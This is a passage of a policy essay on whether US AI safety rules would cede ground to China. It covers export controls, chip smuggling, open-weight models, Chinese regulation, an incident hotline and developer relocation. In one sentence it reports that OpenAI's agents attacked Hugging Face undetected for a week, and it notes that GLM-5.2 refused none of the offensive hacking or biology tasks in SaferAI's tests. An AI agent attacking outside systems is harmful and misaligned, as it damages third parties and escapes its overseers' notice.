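The present controls seem to have gained much less time. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that they make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If each doubling of computing power is worth about three months, having 1.6 times as much is worth about two months. By this rough estimate, the controls have gained about as much time as a 60-day review would take. Chinese companies also spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, so much of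 the American advantage comes from having more money. Chan likewise told Congress that Chinese developers lack capital as well as chips.

Smuggling and rented computers abroad weaken U.S. chip export controls. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licenses for advanced chips in overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Business Standard lists Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as the countries affected.

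The rule took effect on November 19, so nobody can measure its results yet. The 16-fold American advantage in computing power already takes into account what Chinese companies rent abroad, as ChinaTalk points out, so losing that access should set them back further. But if the White House is right about Thailand, Moonshot got around an existing ban, and the new rule will also fail if officials can't find out who is really renting the computers.

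Export controls also make it harder for the United States and China to slow down together. Chinese experts quoted by Qi in the Global Times, a state newspaper, think both sides of the American debate are trying to contain China. From Beijing's point of view, Amodei is asking China to cooperate on safety while trying to keep it behind. The United States might still be right to do both, but it shouldn't assume that China will match its restraint.

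### What a large market can demand

A country can require foreign companies to meet its standards before they sell there, as the EU does. American lawmakers could apply a safety standard to every model sold in the United States, so that China's Moonshot would face the same tests as OpenAI. This would protect American companies from less careful competitors in the American market, but it would not slow a Chinese developer that worked only for Chinese customers or the Chinese military.

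Open-weight models make this harder. A criminal can download one without buying anything from the developer, which then can't control how it is used. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible military uses that the safety group SaferAI gave it.

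But regulators can reach the companies that run these models for others. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the recommended setup has at least 64 specialized chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Few people own that much equipment, so most users have to rent access. A law could require American hosting companies to offer only models that have passed the tests. Well-funded attackers could still use their own computers or a foreign host.

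### Whether safer models sell better

Amodei also argues that safety can be a competitive advantage. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of a particular responsible practice. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect.

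Sales figures are harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, measured traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can choose among hundreds of models. In August 2026, seven of the ten most used were Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap. A year earlier, closed models had taken 96% of the revenue, so customers were willing to pay for something better. But the closed models were also more capable, so we can't tell how much of that money was for safety.

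Customers have a good reason to pay for an agent that doesn't cheat or delete their files, but much less reason to pay for safeguards against biological weapons, which mostly protect other people and sometimes block legitimate questions. Demand for safety may therefore offset some of the cost of a strict standard, but mainly for the faults that customers notice.

### China's own rules

China's rules are stricter than American federal law in one respect. Since August 2023, developers of public AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models with regulators and pass a security assessment before release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Trump, however, told CBS News that "China has no guardrails", Financial Express reports.

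Most of the assessment's 31 risk categories concern political content, discrimination, privacy and reliability. A model can pass by giving approved answers about politics and still help someone write malicious code. The rules also focus on services offered to the public, so they do little to restrict training or internal use.

China's official guidance also covers larger dangers. A 2025 framework includes weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, but it isn't binding. The national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

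Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to assess their models for safety before releasing them. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepSeek has tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication, though it did not publish the results. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model to finish safety work. Its Chinese competitors could have used that delay to catch up, so Chinese companies, like American ones, have to weigh safety work against the risk of losing ground to competitors.

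China's leaders have also spoken in favor of stronger rules. Xi Jinping backed AI development but called for strong regulation and oversight at a 2026 conference in Shanghai, according to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says*. In September China's ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, called for a global framework for governing AI. These speeches make binding Chinese rules on catastrophic risk somewhat more likely, but American lawmakers can't count on them until China publishes a law and enforces it.

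Each country can use a rival's progress as a reason to remove its own safeguards. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that the security challenges of AI require stronger rules. His argument has merit, because a country gains little from winning the race with a system it can't control. But the lead still has value, and a government might reasonably accept some risk to keep it.

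The White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. If American AI agents attacked a Chinese power company, a quick call could help convince Beijing that the US government hadn't ordered it. But a government can't report an attack until the company running the agents discovers it, and OpenAI didn't discover its agents' attack on Hugging Face until a week after it peaked. The hotline also wouldn't limit what either country can build.

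### Whether developers would leave

Some industries move to avoid rules. Shipowners register most of the world's merchant tonnage under foreign flags, often for lower taxes and looser regulation. When China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, the US share of the world's mining power rose from 17% in April to 35% in August, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Miners could move quickly because their machines need little besides electricity and an internet connection.

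Factories have usually responded more gradually. Michael Greenstone's *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (2002) compared American counties with stricter and looser air pollution rules. Over 15 years, the stricter counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of those jobs probably moved to other American counties, so the national loss was smaller. Rema Hanna's *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010) found that American multinationals covered by these rules increased their foreign assets by about 5%. Companies mostly kept their existing plants but shifted some growth abroad.

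Frontier developers would probably do the same. A large data center takes far longer to build than a bitcoin mine, and its owner might need an American export license to equip one abroad. Researchers could refuse to move, and competitors would try to hire them. Investors may be more mobile, but they care about access to American customers. New data centers are the easiest to move abroad. OpenAI, for example, has been involved in a large data center project in the United Arab Emirates since 2025.

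How much developers gain by leaving depends on how Congress writes the law. If it covered only training done in the United States, a company could train its next model abroad and still sell it to Americans. Congress could prevent this by requiring every model sold in the country to meet the same training standards, wherever the developer trained it. If allies adopted the same rule and accepted one another's inspections, as aviation authorities do, a developer could escape the standard only by giving up its customers in all those countries.
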